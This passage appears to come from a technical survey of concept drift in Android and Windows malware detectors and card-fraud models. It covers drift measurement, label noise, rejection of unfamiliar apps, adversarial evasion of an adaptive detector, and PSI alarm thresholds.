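In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded three views of each of 858,859 apps over the same years: the contents of the app's files, its behaviour in a sandbox, and the pattern of calls between its functions. They compared each year with 2013 using the KS statistic, averaged over the features. All three views drifted away from 2013 over time. The call patterns drifted furthest, with the average statistic rising from almost 0 to 0.14 by 2025.

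The best version of LightGBM that combined views averaged an F1 of 0.40 in 2016–2017 and 0.48 in 2018–2025, although the later apps were less like the training data. The benign apps also changed more than the malware did. In Haque and colleagues' tests, the classifiers still handled benign apps well, so much of the change an input monitor measures on such a stream may be harmless.

There is some evidence that a detector's performance is more closely linked to the stability of individual features. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures this stability on Android and Windows and reports that it correlates with performance.

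Kamol and colleagues also trained one classifier on each view and measured how often the three classifiers agreed, which requires no labels. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.77 in 2014 and fell below zero in 2024. In 2024 and 2025, the classifier based on behaviour contradicted the other two on about 30% of apps.

Kappa can be negative even when the classifiers agree on most apps. If two of them flag nothing and the third flags 30% of apps, all three agree on the other 70%, yet kappa is about −0.11, because classifiers that flag so few apps would often agree by chance.

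The 30% figure is easier to use. The three classifiers' error rates must add up to at least 30%, by the same argument as for two models earlier, so at least one classifier is wrong 10% or more of the time. Kamol and colleagues did not build an alarm based on agreement, so we don't know what its false alarm rate or detection delay would be.

### Where the labels come from

A million apps are too many for analysts to label by hand, so Haque and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, which runs each file through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the apps in between. Kamol and colleagues used the same rule. It removes the doubtful cases, which are probably the hardest to classify.

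The verdicts also change. When Haque and colleagues rechecked them, 5.2% of the malware from 2017 and 3.2% from 2018 was now classed as benign, compared with less than 1% in every other year. Antivirus engines also sometimes flag an app they had previously passed, as the original *TESSERACT* (2018) noted, although it assumed that its labels were correct.

Haque and colleagues tested whether doubtful labels explained the decay by repeating their experiment using only malware flagged by exactly four engines, then exactly five, and so on up to 13. Accuracy fell steeply over time in every version, so weak agreement among the engines is unlikely to be the main cause.

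The test can't reveal malware that every antivirus engine misses. The dataset labels such malware benign, so if the classifier misses it too, the error counts as a correct classification. The measured decay may therefore be smaller than the real decay.

### How much of the decay is adversarial?

These collections mix many causes of drift. Android changes, developers adopt new tools, archives collect from different app stores, and malware authors disguise their programs. The missed malware suggests that most of the harm comes from the malicious class, which is one sign of adversarial drift. But the same pattern would appear if old malware families died out and unrelated ones replaced them.

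Another mark of adversarial drift, dependence on the deployed model, is mostly absent here. Researchers trained these classifiers on old data, long after many of the later apps had appeared. Malware authors were presumably adapting to commercial antivirus products and app store checks, not to the classifiers in the experiments. The results show how a model degrades in an environment with adversaries, but an adversary who targets that particular model could make it fail faster.

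### Setting unfamiliar apps aside

Malware classifiers can also abstain on unfamiliar apps, which researchers in this field call rejection. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, present a system for this called Transcendent:

1. The classifier predicts a class for a new app.
2. The system measures how poorly the app fits that class. For a linear classifier, an app fits poorly if it lies close to the decision boundary.
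3. It computes the app's credibility, the share of earlier apps in that class that fit at least as poorly.
4. It rejects the prediction if the credibility is below a threshold for that class.

If 40 of 1,000 earlier benign apps fit as poorly as the new one, its credibility is 4%. Barbero and colleagues set the thresholds using labelled apps from 2014, and the system needed no labels after that. They chose thresholds to maximize F1 on accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15% of apps.

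The tests used Drebin on apps from 2015 to 2018. The most accurate version had an average F1 of 0.95 on the apps it accepted, compared with 0.48 on all apps. A faster version had 0.76 on accepted apps, compared with 0.44 on all apps. When the two versions used the classifier's own probabilities instead of credibility, they reached only 0.53 and 0.39, respectively, on accepted apps.

In the faster version, F1 on the rejected apps was 0 in every month. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have been wrong about all of them, but a score of 0 means only that it caught none of the rejected malware. F1 doesn't count benign apps that a classifier correctly passes, so it doesn't measure how many benign apps the system sent for review.

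Rejected apps can create too much review work. The system rejected about 26 apps a day in this experiment, and the rate rose over the years. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play Store and that an average company can review about 80 files a day. At 10,000 apps a day, rejecting 15% would mean 1,500 reviews a day.

Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model is degrading, which would make rejection an unsupervised detector. Like other methods based on confidence, it misses malware that lies well inside the benign region, because the system gives that malware high credibility and accepts it.

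Their data at least avoided a problem with an earlier test of the method, which created drift by joining two separate malware collections. That drift was probably easier to detect because the training and test malware differed far more (a relative entropy of about 697, compared with 190 for the dated apps).

### Does rejection keep working?

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score on apps newer than the training data. Its main dataset, Hypercube, has about nine benign apps for each piece of malware. The models were trained on apps from 2021 and then received labels each month for the 400 apps they classified with the least confidence. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

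In a separate calculation, Herzog and colleagues aimed to reject 400 apps a month, setting each month's threshold without labels from the previous six months' scores. The table shows five of the combinations. HCC, a neural network, appears twice, once with its ordinary confidence as the score and once with a measure of how badly an app fits with its nearest neighbours in the training data. The last column gives the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a right one, in the first and last six months.

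| Classifier and score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Errors among the 400 least certain apps | Wrong ranked above right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, own confidence | 43.5% | 43.6% | 30.6% | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, own confidence | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| HCC, own confidence | 39.1% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 0.64 → 0.65 |
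| HCC, fit with neighbours | 39.1% | 43.2% | 17.2% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

Reviewing 400 apps chosen at random would have caught 11.7% of the errors on average. Every score did better than that, but none would have caught even a third of the errors.

For nine of the 16 combinations, rejecting uncertain apps lowered F1 on the accepted apps. This happens when the least certain predictions include many correct detections of malware, because F1 falls when those are removed and is unaffected by the removal of correctly passed benign apps. The rejected malware would still go to an analyst, so a lower F1 on accepted apps doesn't mean the whole system catches less malware.

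All four versions of Transcendent improved F1 on accepted apps by 6 to 7 percentage points, far less than in the original test. The two tests differed in several ways, including the apps, the monthly updates and the use of unlabelled scores to set the thresholds, so it isn't clear which difference reduced the benefit.

Some models were wrong most often on the apps where they should have been most reliable. One method, CADE, treats an app as familiar if it lies close to the centre of a known class. Among the most familiar 1% of apps, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. Malware that successfully imitates benign apps would produce this pattern, but Herzog and colleagues studied natural drift and did not test for imitation.

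The rejection rate gave little warning of the decline. F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month for all 16 combinations, yet 13 of them rejected fewer apps than intended, and for 12 of those the shortfall tended to grow. This may be partly because fewer apps arrived over time. The monthly number ranged from 5,600 down to 1,700, so a threshold based on earlier, busier months would reject fewer than 400. The threshold also followed recent scores, which lets it adjust to slow change as a sliding reference window does.

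Accuracy and the quality of the confidence score can move in opposite directions. On an older dataset with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose over time, while the probability that a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An operator who checked only F1 would not have noticed that the model's confidence had become useless for finding errors.

### Results depend heavily on the dataset

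Monthly labels helped in Kamol and colleagues' tests. HCC, updated with 400 labels a month, had an F1 of 0.71 on apps from 2018 to 2025, whereas models using the same features without updates scored 0.28 to 0.36. HCC reached only 0.39 on Hypercube with the same number of labels. The two studies chose the labelled apps differently, and Kamol and colleagues' data contain a larger share of malware, which tends to raise F1.

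CADE varied just as much. Haque and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.89 on an older dataset that ends in 2018 and at 0.44 on their own. Herzog and colleagues ran five methods on three older datasets. Most held steady or improved on two of the datasets and declined only slightly on the third. A detector that performs well on one collection of real malware may therefore do badly on another, even if both are in time order.

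Fewer labels may be needed than these experiments suggest. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* reports that combining two methods, choosing informative files to label and learning from unlabelled ones, can cut labelling by up to 90% and still perform comparably to retraining on every label.

### An adaptive detector under attack

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests whether a detector that adapts to drift also withstands deliberate evasion. The detector, AdvDA, converts each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. During training, it learns similar internal features for old and new programs, so that what it learned from labelled old programs carries over to new malware.

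The old data came from March to May 2024. From July, AdvDA was retrained each month with 500 randomly chosen labelled programs from that month and tested on the next month's malware. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

Li and colleagues considered two adversaries. The white-box adversary knows everything about the model and makes small changes to the image, and the changed image need not correspond to a working program. The black-box adversary can only submit programs and see their scores, and must keep the malware working. An attack succeeds if the detector misses malware it had previously caught.

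For each defence, Li and colleagues continued AdvDA's training on altered examples. The table gives averages over five months and three false alarm settings, from 0.5% to 2%. The white-box column is for the stronger of two levels of change.

| Training on altered examples | White-box success | Black-box success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weaker image changes, old and new data | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
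| Stronger image changes, old and new data | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Altered programs, new data only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Altered programs, old and new data | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Adapting to drift did not protect against the white-box adversary. Training on weaker image changes cut that adversary's success to 3.2% when the attack was equally weak, but it gave little protection against stronger changes. Neither type of training reliably protected against the other type of attack.

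Against weak image changes, altering the old data as well as the new cut the attack's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2%. Against altered programs, it added little protection and more than halved the share of ordinary malware caught. Li and colleagues explain that image changes follow general patterns that carry over from old programs to new ones, while changes to a working program are specific to that program. For the more realistic black-box threat, they recommend training on altered new programs only. This took about three times as long as ordinary training, compared with 77 times when they altered the old programs too.

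The undefended detector surprisingly resisted the black-box attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against the MalConv detector. Li and colleagues attribute this resistance to both the image network and the features shared between old and new data. MalConv has neither, so the comparison doesn't show whether adapting to drift helped.

The attack figures cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught, between 54 and 541 programs in each setting. These were probably the easiest cases to detect. Even without an attack, the detector missed about 30% of new malware, which is more than the black-box attack added.

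Each month's attack also consisted of a single round. The altered programs did not enter the next month's training data, and there was no drift alarm for the adversary to avoid or set off. None of the malware studies described here lets an adversary respond to a drift detector, so they can't show how long a detector's alarms would remain useful once adversaries knew about it.

### Evidence from card fraud

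Fraud data would test unsupervised alarms more directly, because banks eventually receive labels for many of the payments they monitored. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes one attempt in this setting, PRODEM, which trains a second model to predict each month's loss of performance from signals available before the labels. The paper concludes that PRODEM shows such estimates are feasible, but notes that the data belong to Mastercard and that the reliability of the signals is not established. The paper's own experiment, described earlier, used artificial drift, so no fraudster was adapting to the model.

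In practice, many financial companies rely on a simple rule instead. They divide a feature or the model's score into ranges and compute the Population Stability Index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

A value above 0.2 conventionally signals a significant change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rates.

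A PSI threshold of 0.2 would be far too high for the example bank. When fraudsters evade the model and daily flags fall from 130 to 70, the PSI for the split between flagged and passed payments is about 0.004. If the 60 extra frauds raise evening supermarket payments from 10% to 10.6% of the stream, the PSI for the split between those payments and all others is about 0.0004. Evening supermarket payments would have to grow to about 27% of the stream before the PSI reached 0.2.
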